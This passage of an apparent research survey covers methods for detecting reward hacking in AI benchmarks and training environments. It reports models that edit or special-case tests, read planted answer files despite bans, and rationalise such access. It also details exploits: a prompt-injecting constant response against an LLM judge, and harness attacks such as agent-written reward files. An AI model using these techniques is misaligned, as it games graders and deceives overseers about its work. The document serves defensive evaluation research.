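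Zheng and colleagues tried plain constant responses that praised themselves, claimed to meet every criterion or told the judge to choose them. The ones they report won less than 1% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant response that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. The judge failed to identify where the submission ended and treated the fake text as the real comparison. Both responses in the fake comparison were blank, so the judge defaulted to its usual preference for the first one, and they had arranged the text so that this favoured their entry in either position. This constant response had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%.

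Finally, they put a string of optimised characters in front of it. They changed the string at random, kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose their entry, and repeated this for up to 384 steps. They used only ten instructions from a separate public dataset, so they did not fit the string to the benchmark's questions. The win rate rose to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. Without the benchmark's length adjustment, the win rate was 76.9%. The adjustment raised it because the constant was short.

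Submitting an empty answer takes no knowledge of the grader and tests only whether it gives credit for a blank submission. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found their optimised constant by attacking the judge, knowing the layout of its prompt and able to query it as often as they liked. Their entry still counts as a null agent because it ignores the question. A builder who had tried only plain constants would have concluded that the judge was sound.

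Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever the grader rewards, so a judge that correctly rejects a blank reply at the start of training may not reject what the model produces later. However, Zheng and colleagues started from a text designed to confuse the judge, and a model that starts from ordinary answers might never produce anything like it.

Zheng and colleagues called for defences against cheating, and the 2025 checklist later included an item on whether a judge resists adversarial inputs. WebArena failed that item. In 2026, the Berkeley group listed seven recurring flaws, including judge prompts that contain an agent's unsanitised text, according to a summary on daily.dev.

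### Damaging the reference answer

A grader can reject an empty submission and accept a reference solution but still pass a great deal of wrong work in between. Rajan tested for this with grader mutation, which damages the reference solution's output in a known way and submits the result to the real grader. If the damaged output is clearly wrong and still passes, the grader is too loose.

Rajan applied this to Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose tasks produce scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A script generated 780 damaged outputs for 40 tasks without using a language model. It multiplied values by a constant, added noise, shuffled rows, cut files short, and replaced numbers with a single value or with "not a number", the marker for an undefined result.

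The graders for 35 of the 40 tasks accepted nothing that was clearly wrong by more than their stated precision. Four were too loose and accepted outputs with larger errors. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a degenerate submission in which the location of every optimum was "not a number".

Attacks by language models had missed all five faults. Rajan had tried single-attempt attacks on the benchmark and also given an agent up to an hour per task to get past the grader without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. The agent passed none of the 61 tasks it finished, which included four of the five with loose graders. Rajan attributes this to attackers looking for shortcuts, whereas mutation finds tolerances that are too wide and fields the grader never reads.

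The two kinds of fault are not equally important for training. If the grader never reads a field, a model can learn to skip part of the work. A wide tolerance mostly rewards answers that are nearly right, although Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed that this can stall learning.

Someone also has to decide which damaged outputs are wrong. Shuffled rows may be harmless if their order has no meaning, and a small change of scale may be within the precision the field expects. Rajan fixed four of the five graders so that they rejected every listed mutant and still accepted the reference. The fifth accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34. Rajan left that grader unchanged because only a specialist could say how far a legitimate method might underestimate the values.

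Mutation is easiest when the output is data. For a coding task, a builder could undo one part of the gold patch at a time and rerun the tests. If they still pass, either that part was unnecessary or the tests don't cover it.

### What zero passes prove

Suppose a null agent passes none of *n* tasks. If the tasks are an independent random sample from a larger set, and the agent would pass a share *p* of that set, the probability of seeing no passes is

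(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no passes in 50 tasks, the true share could still be as high as 6%. To bring the limit down to 1%, a builder needs about 300 tasks without a pass.

Tasks from one family are rarely independent, because they share code. A thousand tasks with one grader may be closer to one observation of that grader than to a thousand, and the 0.3% limit would then be far too low. Running a deterministic null agent repeatedly on the same task also adds nothing to *n*. A builder who has run the agent on every existing task already knows those results, and needs the formula only for tasks the template has yet to generate.

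The limit also applies only to the agent that scored zero. Rajan's attacking agent passed none of 61 science tasks, which would put its true success rate below about 5% if the tasks were independent. Mutation still found faults in 5 of 40 graders (12.5%). This is consistent with the limit, which describes the agent's success rate and not the share of graders with faults.

Zhu and colleagues overlook this in a model report on the BIRD database benchmark, which they wrote to show good practice. They report that a do-nothing agent scores 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". But a null agent could not have detected two faults in BIRD. They state in the same report that almost 12% of the reference queries are wrong, and they found in their own assessment that BIRD did not restore its database between runs.

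A null agent also cannot detect exploits that require action, because it can collect only the credit that the starting state or a trivial answer already earns. The exploits on SWE-bench and SWE-Lancer, for example, involve tampering with the test results or the tests themselves.

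## Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts

A builder can look for exploits that require action by giving a working agent a task with no honest solution and leaving the rest of the harness unchanged. If the agent still earns reward, it must have found another way to get it.

Anthropic (2025) reported results on impossible coding tasks in its Claude 4 system card, the report on how it tested those models. (It later corrected some of the figures.) *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), published later that year, describes a way to turn ordinary coding benchmarks into impossible ones.

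### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong and colleagues keep the written specification but change the tests so that no correct program can pass. Suppose, as an invented example, the specification asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word. The original tests expect 1 for "cat" and 3 for "banana".

| Version | Expected for "cat" | Expected for "banana" | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
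| Original | 1 | 3 | A correct function |
| One-off | 2 | 3 | Only a function that gets "cat" wrong |
| Conflicting | Both 1 and 2 | 3 | No function that always gives the same answer for the same word |

A one-off mutation changes one expected value. The obvious way to pass is to write a correct function and add an exception for "cat". A conflicting mutation keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected value. A single exception can't satisfy both tests, so the agent has to change the tests, interfere with how they compare values, or make the function return a different value on the second call.

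An agent can also pass a one-off version by accident. "Cat" has two consonants and "banana" has three, so a function that mistakenly counts consonants passes both tests. More tests make such accidents less likely, and a conflicting mutation rules them out.

Zhong and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write both kinds of mutation for two benchmarks. This produced 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the gold patch and an empty patch against the changed tests, as in ordinary validation, but required both patches to fail. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off mutations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run it on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

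The agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to follow the specification, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and never to modify the tests. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes.

### Cheating rates in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

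Most newer results are higher. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that four 2026 models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks. But *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports much lower rates on the LiveCodeBench tasks: 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Every one of those cheats was a special case written for the altered test.

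Anthropic's system cards now report hacking rates with and without a prompt that tells the model not to hack. The figures below come from secondary sources, namely *Reward Hacking* (a page of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card) and an All Things How article on Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Impossible coding tasks, no prompt | With an anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
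| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small test, perhaps of 40 attempts. If so, without the prompt, Mythos Preview cheated in only three fewer attempts than Opus 4.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt's effect on Opus 4.7 is less likely to be due to chance.

The notes also give results for impossible tasks in a graphical interface. The anti-hacking prompt cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. A warning can therefore fail to reduce hacking, or perhaps even draw the model's attention to the possibility of cheating.

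### What changes the rate

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and all four forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop if the tests contradicted the specification. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. Prompts had less effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

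Cheating also depends on the agents' access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

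Averaged over all the models, allowing multiple submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop had a larger effect. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

These measures are less reassuring in training than in ordinary use. If a prompt cuts cheating to 1%, the exploit still works and the optimiser can reinforce it, so the builder has to find out how the remaining 1% passed.

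### Does a pass prove cheating?

Treating a pass as cheating assumes that no legitimate solution exists, that the agent could know the specification takes priority over the tests, and that the grader otherwise works as it did before.

Checking that the gold patch fails supports the assumption that no legitimate solution exists, but doesn't prove it, because a different correct solution might pass. Biyani and Dvijotham classified 349 mutated SWE-bench tasks and found 51 in which the altered test concerned behaviour that the issue never specifies. In one, the issue is about the dimensions of stacked matrices, but the altered test expects 8 instead of 6 for an entry in a matrix product. A program that returns 8 gets the arithmetic wrong but doesn't contradict the issue.

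This weakness is too small to explain the high rates. Biyani and Dvijotham appear to have used the same set of tasks as Zhong and colleagues, judging by the number of tasks. If they did, and if GPT-5 passed all 51 of the doubtful one-off tasks, it would still have passed about 72% of the other 298.

The prompt determines whether the agent could know which instruction takes priority. An agent told to both follow the specification and pass all the tests has contradictory instructions, and the rates above 85% partly show how models resolve them. Even with a clear prompt, an agent may misread the task. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the old name and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had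 misunderstood the task or was making an excuse.

The assumption about the grader is the easiest to break by accident. SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the agent, but Zhong and colleagues exposed them and let agents edit them. An agent that passes by editing the tests has used access that the original benchmark doesn't give it. To find flaws in a training environment, a builder should change only the expected values and keep the file permissions, network access and visible tests that the agent will have in training.

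### Why the route matters more than the rate

An impossible task can measure a model's inclination to cheat or reveal a flaw in an environment. The cheating rate is the right measure of inclination, and it also matters whether the agent knew it was breaking the rules. These facts are not much help in finding a flaw, because if an agent can change the reported test results even once, the harness needs repair, whether or not the agent understood the instructions.

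The builder therefore needs to sort the passes by how the agent achieved them. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to classify passes into four kinds. Some agents modified the tests. Others changed how their program compares values, so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the expected one. Others recorded extra information between calls, such as how often a test had called a function, and used it to give contradictory answers. The rest special-cased the tests by recognising a particular input and returning the expected output.

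Models with similar cheating rates used quite different routes. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four routes in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of theirs. A builder who runs only one model may miss a route that another model would find.

The following tally is invented. It compares two environment families, each with 200 impossible tasks.

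| Route to reward | Family A | Family B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replaced the test files before grading | 52 | 2 |
| Added an exception for the altered test | 5 | 55 |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 3 |
| Total passes | 60 | 60 |
| Cheating rate | 30% | 30% |

Both families have the same cheating rate, but the evidence of a widespread shared exploit is strong only in Family A. Replacing the test files would also work on the original tasks, without the agent writing any correct code. If the harness restored the original files before grading, it would block 52 of the 60 passes.

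In Family B, most agents wrote a separate exception for each altered test. These exceptions would earn nothing extra on the original tasks, where a correct function already passes, so the builder learns a lot about the model from them but little about the harness. The two replaced test files still need investigation, because both families may have the same weakness even if agents rarely exploit it in B.

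Special-casing is more serious when an agent copies the expected output for every visible test instead of solving the task. It could do the same on the original tasks, as happened with one of the exploits that Jose and Stastny left open. This exploit is shared because it works wherever the agent can see all the tests that determine its reward. The tally should therefore count full hard-coding separately from a single exception added to a working program.

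A family with no passes isn't necessarily safe, because the agent may not have been trying to cheat.

### Tasks that are impossible by accident

Builders also make impossible tasks by accident, usually because a test requires something that the instruction omits or contradicts. This is worse in training than in a benchmark, because the optimiser reinforces any attempt that passes by cheating, while honest attempts can't earn any reward.

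The problem is common even in carefully checked benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop relying on that benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve. According to a summary by Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or the problem description, including tests that reject working solutions.

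That is about 82 tasks. OpenAI chose the sample from tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. But SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so at least 16% of them were faulty even if every task outside the sample was sound.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had suggested as a replacement. Frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used an automated pipeline to search the tasks, the models' attempts and the records of their failures for likely faults, and judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

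If that share applies to the public tasks, only 70% were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have been broken because they were too easy to pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, or it may have remembered the official fix, since OpenAI also found SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated. A pass on a task with an unstated requirement is therefore worth investigating even if the submitted code is correct.

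### Comparing the parts of a task

Running the reference solution won't reliably find these faults, because the person who wrote the solution often made the same assumptions as the person who wrote the grader. BenchGuard, the auditing system in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, instead asks a language model to compare the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings and report any contradictions.

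Tu, Wang and colleagues ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. They found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. In one task, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read another. In another, the instruction required molecules in SMILES, a standard text notation, but the grader checked for drug names, so an agent had to ignore the requested format to pass.

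The best single model found 10 of the 12 faults from the task files alone. BenchGuard itself had found all 12, so this result doesn't show how many faults the system misses. A fairer test used 24 faults that experts had independently corrected in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Five models together identified 20 of them, compared with 13 for the best single model, but they also produced 383 findings for people to sort through.

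### Proving that a task is broken

Biyani and Dvijotham try to provide stronger evidence than a model's opinion. Their system, SpecGuard, uses Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. One agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small program that models the intended behaviour. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks whether the modelled behaviour fails any of the translated tests. If it does, the system has a certificate for the claim

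¬∃*f* : Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

which means that no implementation *f* can satisfy both the specification and the tests.

In one example, the issue specifies four-digit years, so the year 1 becomes "0001", but an altered test expects "001". The program that models the issue returns "0001", and Lean confirms that this doesn't match the test's expected value, without a coding agent having to attempt the task.

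The certificate is only as reliable as the translations. Biyani and Dvijotham manually checked 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. One certificate gave the right verdict without comparing the specification with what the test required, so Lean had correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement.

On the mutated SWE-bench tasks, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and certified up to 51.1%, though with different models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57.0%, slightly fewer than the 60.2% detected by a panel of five judgments from the same model. However, the panel labeled the remaining 39.8% sound, while SpecGuard labeled only 8.1% of all the conflicts sound and returned "inconclusive" for the other 34.9%.

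Its false-alarm rate of 6.0% also matters if few tasks are broken. In a family of 1,000 tasks with 50 real conflicts, the GPT-5.6 Sol version would flag about 29 of them along with 57 sound tasks. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, since Biyani and Dvijotham measured it on original SWE-bench tasks, some of which may contain real conflicts.

A builder with plenty of tasks could also set aside the inconclusive ones. This would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also remove about 24% of the unaltered tasks. It would remove more of the complicated tasks, because SpecGuard is often inconclusive on those that require long calculations.

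The best test of SpecGuard's practical use is a set of 22 naturally occurring conflicts that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from public software projects. SpecGuard identified nine, eight of them with certificates. It declared one task sound and reached no conclusion on the other twelve. It is therefore better at confirming some conflicts than at ruling them out across a whole family of tasks, and a "no conflict" verdict doesn't prove that a task has a solution.

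### Impossible questions and generated rubrics

Many tasks have no tests. Instead, a language model grades responses using a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, that another model has often written. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 questions that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. As with the τ-bench requests that an agent should refuse, an honest response is possible and should earn reward, but it has to explain why the question has no definite answer.

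Each question comes with a certificate listing the claims that an honest answer may and may not make. The model that writes the rubric doesn't see the certificate. An attacking model reads the finished rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible, and a judge scores it alongside a prepared honest answer. Qin and colleagues count the rubric as exploited if

*J*(attack) ≥ *J*(honest) and the attack violates the certificate

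where *J* is the judge's score.

One task was to give the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no probability and no trials of whether the drug prevents infection. The generated rubric still gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, which treated a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

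Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 of the questions and found that between 8% and 26% of the rubrics were exploitable. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to match the certificates had no failures on the same 45 questions, so a grader can score these questions without rewarding false claims.

The exact rates are uncertain because another language model is used to judge whether an answer violates the certificate. Qin and colleagues ran three different checkers on the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, and got exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The other two checkers also flagged all 15 violations that the first one found, but all three relied on the same certificates and could share mistakes.

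How a rubric goes wrong also shows whether the flaw is shared. A wrong inference about ivermectin affects one task, but a rubric generator that routinely deducts points for uncertainty could create the same exploit across a family of tasks. Qin and colleagues included 48 answerable questions, 36 of which look impossible, to catch rubrics that make the opposite mistake and always reward refusal. Such a rubric would do well on the impossible questions and badly on the answerable ones.

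### Planting a known shortcut

Passing an impossible task shows that an agent cheated but doesn't directly show how. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a known shortcut to a task that an agent can solve honestly, and records whether the agent uses it. No person or judging model has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

They first did this in text-based games. The agent had access to files that might contain the solution, a bug in the game's code or the instructions given to its opponent. The hack rate was the share of three-game runs in which the agent used the shortcut. Across 12 models, it averaged 12.7% for the hidden solution and 34.8% for the bug. A model's hack rate on one shortcut was a poor predictor of its rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs.

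Roth, Bercovich and Efroni then applied the method to 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. A script put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" that the agent could reach, and file monitors recorded any access. The models attempted the tasks under several different instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which each model accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning about hacking | Told not to read the folder |
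|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a builder can't name an exploit that nobody has found yet. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models but stopped none of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files more often. With this warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so agents weren't using the shortcut only as a last resort.

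Access is certain in these experiments, but it is less clear whether this counts as cheating. The folder contains a note meant to discourage exploration, but the text printed in the appendix explains what the files are for without expressly forbidding anyone to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference implementation, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The access rates under an explicit ban are stronger evidence of disobedience, though in one of those runs GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files didn't cover running them.

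### Choosing between the two designs

Impossible tasks are better for finding unknown exploits because they can reveal any route to reward, including one the builder never considered. Planted shortcuts reveal only the routes the builder chose to monitor. Roth and colleagues describe their method as "sound but not complete" because every recorded access is real, but an agent could use some other exploit without triggering the monitors.

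Planted shortcuts can detect two behaviours that impossible tasks miss. An agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, or it may look at the answers and still fail. The final reward can't distinguish the first from honest success or the second from honest failure, but the access log records both.

The two designs also rank models differently. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on both, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most but cheated least on ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks. Agents also used planted shortcuts more on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier ones. A likely reason is that an agent must understand a program fairly well to special-case its tests, but can copy a solution without understanding the program.

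A builder can plant a shortcut in a harness to check whether a search for flaws works. If an agent sent to attack the harness misses a solution left in a nearby folder, its failure to find anything else is only weak evidence that the harness is sound. The planted shortcut doesn't show whether the original harness was safe, since the builder added it.

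## Adversarial agents that attack the harness

In harness red-teaming, the builder tells an agent to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks, then lets the harness score the result as usual. The aim is to find what the harness allows, so the agent's inclination to cheat unprompted matters much less.

### The rules of the attack

The exercise needs rules, because anyone who runs an evaluation can get a perfect score by editing the grader first. Wang, Li and colleagues, the Berkeley group behind the Agent-Eval Checklist, set these rules for BenchJack, their automated system for attacking agent benchmarks:

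- The attack starts the evaluation through the official entry point, which is the command an ordinary user would run.
- The attacker changes nothing in the benchmark's files beforehand, least of all the grader.
- The attack goes through the benchmark's standard agent program. If there isn't a working one, the attacker may use only the tools that the example agents have.
- The exploit relies only on information that a model could see, and actions that it could take, during the evaluation. Memorised answers don't count.
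- The exploit doesn't depend on a mistake by the operator, such as a misconfigured judge.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between reward hacking and what they call developer-assisted cheating, in which a developer leaks answers or privileged information to the agent. They point out that no repair to a grader can stop a developer who controls the harness. The distinction also matters in training because the optimiser can reinforce only what the model itself does, so an exploit that needs the operator's help does not threaten the reward.

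To stay within the rules, BenchJack usually keeps the standard agent program but replaces its language model with scripted replies. The agent program carries out these replies as if a model had written them. If the harness then reports a high score, a model could have earned it by taking the same actions.

The rules do not limit what the attacker knows in advance. BenchJack reads all the benchmark's code, including the grader, which a model under test often can't see. A working exploit therefore proves that permitted actions lead to reward, but not that a model would think of them. Some models do find such exploits without being told to look. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories. They also cite a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7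 Sonnet hacked in more than 30% of its evaluation runs.

### From a map to a working exploit

BenchJack is built around a coding agent, Claude Code in the published experiments, and takes it through three main stages.

During reconnaissance, the adversarial agent locates the evaluation's entry point, scoring code, task files and any calls to a judging model. Most importantly, it traces each place where the grader reads data that the agent under test can influence, such as a log file, a web page or a submitted patch. It also lists every task and estimates the cost of a full run.

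The agent then runs the flaw scan, which covers eight classes of flaw. For each class, it must answer "present", "absent" or "uncertain" and cite the relevant lines of code. It records each flaw in a ledger, with its severity and the tasks it affects.

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, speed up both stages. One rule finds every place where the grader runs text as code, and another tool checks the container recipes for unnecessary permissions. These tools are less useful for logic errors, such as a scoring path that skips a check. In the instructions for BenchJack, Wang, Li and colleagues warn that the tools may flag harmless code and will certainly miss some flaws, so the agent also has to read the surrounding code.

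In the last stage, the agent writes a script that runs the evaluation from start to finish and passes as many tasks as possible. It then receives a second prompt to reread the script, check it against the rules, fix any violations and list only the tasks that the exploit passed. Wang, Li and colleagues chose the score as the target because it is much easier to verify than a claim about a flaw.

The check on the rules is weaker than the check on the score, because the same coding agent writes the exploit and decides whether it is fair. The WebArena exploit seems to break the rules in one way, since the script that stood in for the agent's model also answered the calls to the judging model, which no model under test could do. Wang, Li and colleagues list leaked answers and loose text matching as WebArena's main flaws, so the high score there may not depend on this detail.

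### Eight classes of flaw

The classes are the ones behind the Agent-Eval Checklist. Most of the examples below come from benchmarks that Wang, Li and colleagues audited.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The tests run in the container where the agent worked, so files it left there can affect the grading. |
| Answers shipped with the test | A public code repository contains every question together with its answer. |
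| Running the agent's input as code | A database grader executes some answers as programs, so an answer can change how the grader compares results. |
| Prompt injection into a judge | The harness pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt unmarked, so the answer can pose as instructions. |
| Weak string matching | One long reply that lists common numbers and words contains the right answer to many questions. |
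| Gaps in the evaluation logic | A submission makes the scoring code crash, and the harness doesn't count the missing score as a failure. |
| Trusting untrusted output | The harness reads the reward from a file that the agent could have written. |
| Excessive permissions | A container has control over the software that runs all the containers on the machine. |

The classes overlap. Wang, Li and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate isolation failure but list its main flaw as trusting untrusted output. Both descriptions are accurate. Running the agent's input as code is a separate problem from poor isolation, because a grader on a different server can still execute a malicious answer.

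### One task or every task

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the audit. On nine of them, the exploits passed nearly every task without solving any.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench |
| Isolation failure and trusting untrusted output | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE |
| Trusting untrusted output | SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld |
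| Running the agent's input as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Shipped answers and logic gaps | MLE-bench |
| Shipped answers and weak string matching | WebArena |

The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task with different graders. The exploit passed all the database tasks but didn't work on the rest. Some of the other rates may be less exact than they look, because BenchJack can test an exploit on a sample of tasks when a full run would be expensive.

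The audit also recorded 219 separate flaws. These are weaker evidence than the ten exploits, because the agent enters a flaw in the ledger before anyone has shown that exploiting it earns reward. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark.

This is probably because a flaw can affect every task that uses the code containing it. A benchmark has code written for one task and code shared by all its tasks, but often little code shared by only some of them. AgentBench does have such code, and its exploit covers one group of tasks. The pattern may look slightly stronger in the ledger than it is, because the agent can mark a flaw as affecting "all tasks" with one entry but has to list the tasks for anything narrower.

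Isolation failures were less common than several other kinds of flaw, but each one tended to expose every task at once. The more common code execution flaws and logic gaps usually required a separate exploit for each task. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger. In a hypothetical family of 1,000 tasks, 40 flaws that each affect a different task would expose 4% of the tasks, while a single flaw in the harness could expose all of them.

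A flaw that affects every task is present in whichever task the attacker tries, so a builder with a limited budget can find it by running a long, determined attack on a few tasks. Finding flaws in individual tasks requires at least a brief attack on each one.

### The April demonstration

The Berkeley group had already published attacks on eight agent benchmarks in April 2026, including FieldWorkArena, whose grader accepted an empty answer. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Those figures come from a chart caption. The article's text gives five perfect scores and a sixth of roughly 100%, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

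The April attack succeeded least often on OSWorld, but in the later audit BenchJack passed more than 90% of OSWorld's tasks. The two attacks may have differed in their rules or set-up, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, a builder who had seen only the April result could have concluded that about a quarter of the tasks were safe.

Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that traditional software projects had an explicit system design stage, which many agent benchmarks skip. The flaws that the BenchJack audit found are consistent with this explanation, since developers decide early whether the agent and grader share a container and rarely revisit that decision.

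### Three counts of hackable terminal tasks

BenchJack looks for one exploit that covers a whole benchmark. In three other papers, overlapping teams attacked command-line tasks one at a time. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public collections and added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked the tasks without seeing the grader's source code.

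From more than 40,000 attempts, Bercovich and colleagues identified 395 candidate tasks, using a language model to judge which attempts were hacks. They attacked these tasks again more thoroughly, checked some of the results by hand and confirmed 331 as hackable. Zhong, Segal and colleagues give a different total in a later paper, as do Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*.

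| | Terminal Wrench (April) | Zhong, Segal and colleagues (June) | Zeng and colleagues (October) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks attacked | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| From SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| From the four other collections | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| In Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20 with it. Subtracting these 108 duplicates from the 1,968 tasks leaves 1,860. Zhong, Segal and colleagues removed duplicates from their count of hackable tasks but not from the total, so their reported rate of 16% should be about 17%.

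The rise to 409 is harder to explain, and Zeng and colleagues give no reason for it. All three papers report 3,632 successful hacks by the same three models, and Terminal Wrench's hacks and honest solutions add up to 4,848, the number of passing attempts in both later papers. The three papers almost certainly describe the same attacks, so new exploits can't account for the increase. 409 is even higher than the 395 candidates from the first round of Terminal Wrench.

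The often-quoted result that 47 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were hackable needs particular caution. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the better-supported estimate is that these attackers could hack 17% to 18% of the tasks. The papers agree closely about SETA, a set of 1,376 automatically generated tasks for training agents, of which about 17% were hackable. That figure is the most relevant here for anyone building training environments.

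Zhong, Segal and colleagues describe a SETA task in which the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it without setting up a display by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process that looked like the real one, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that always gave the expected output. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the other two open.

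Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits are specific to each task and don't attack the harness. The most common type, found in 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks, was a submission that passed the tests but contained no real logic. But Zhong, Segal and colleagues saw the same patterns on many tasks, such as reading answers from unprotected files and replacing system programs, so some of the exploits are shared.

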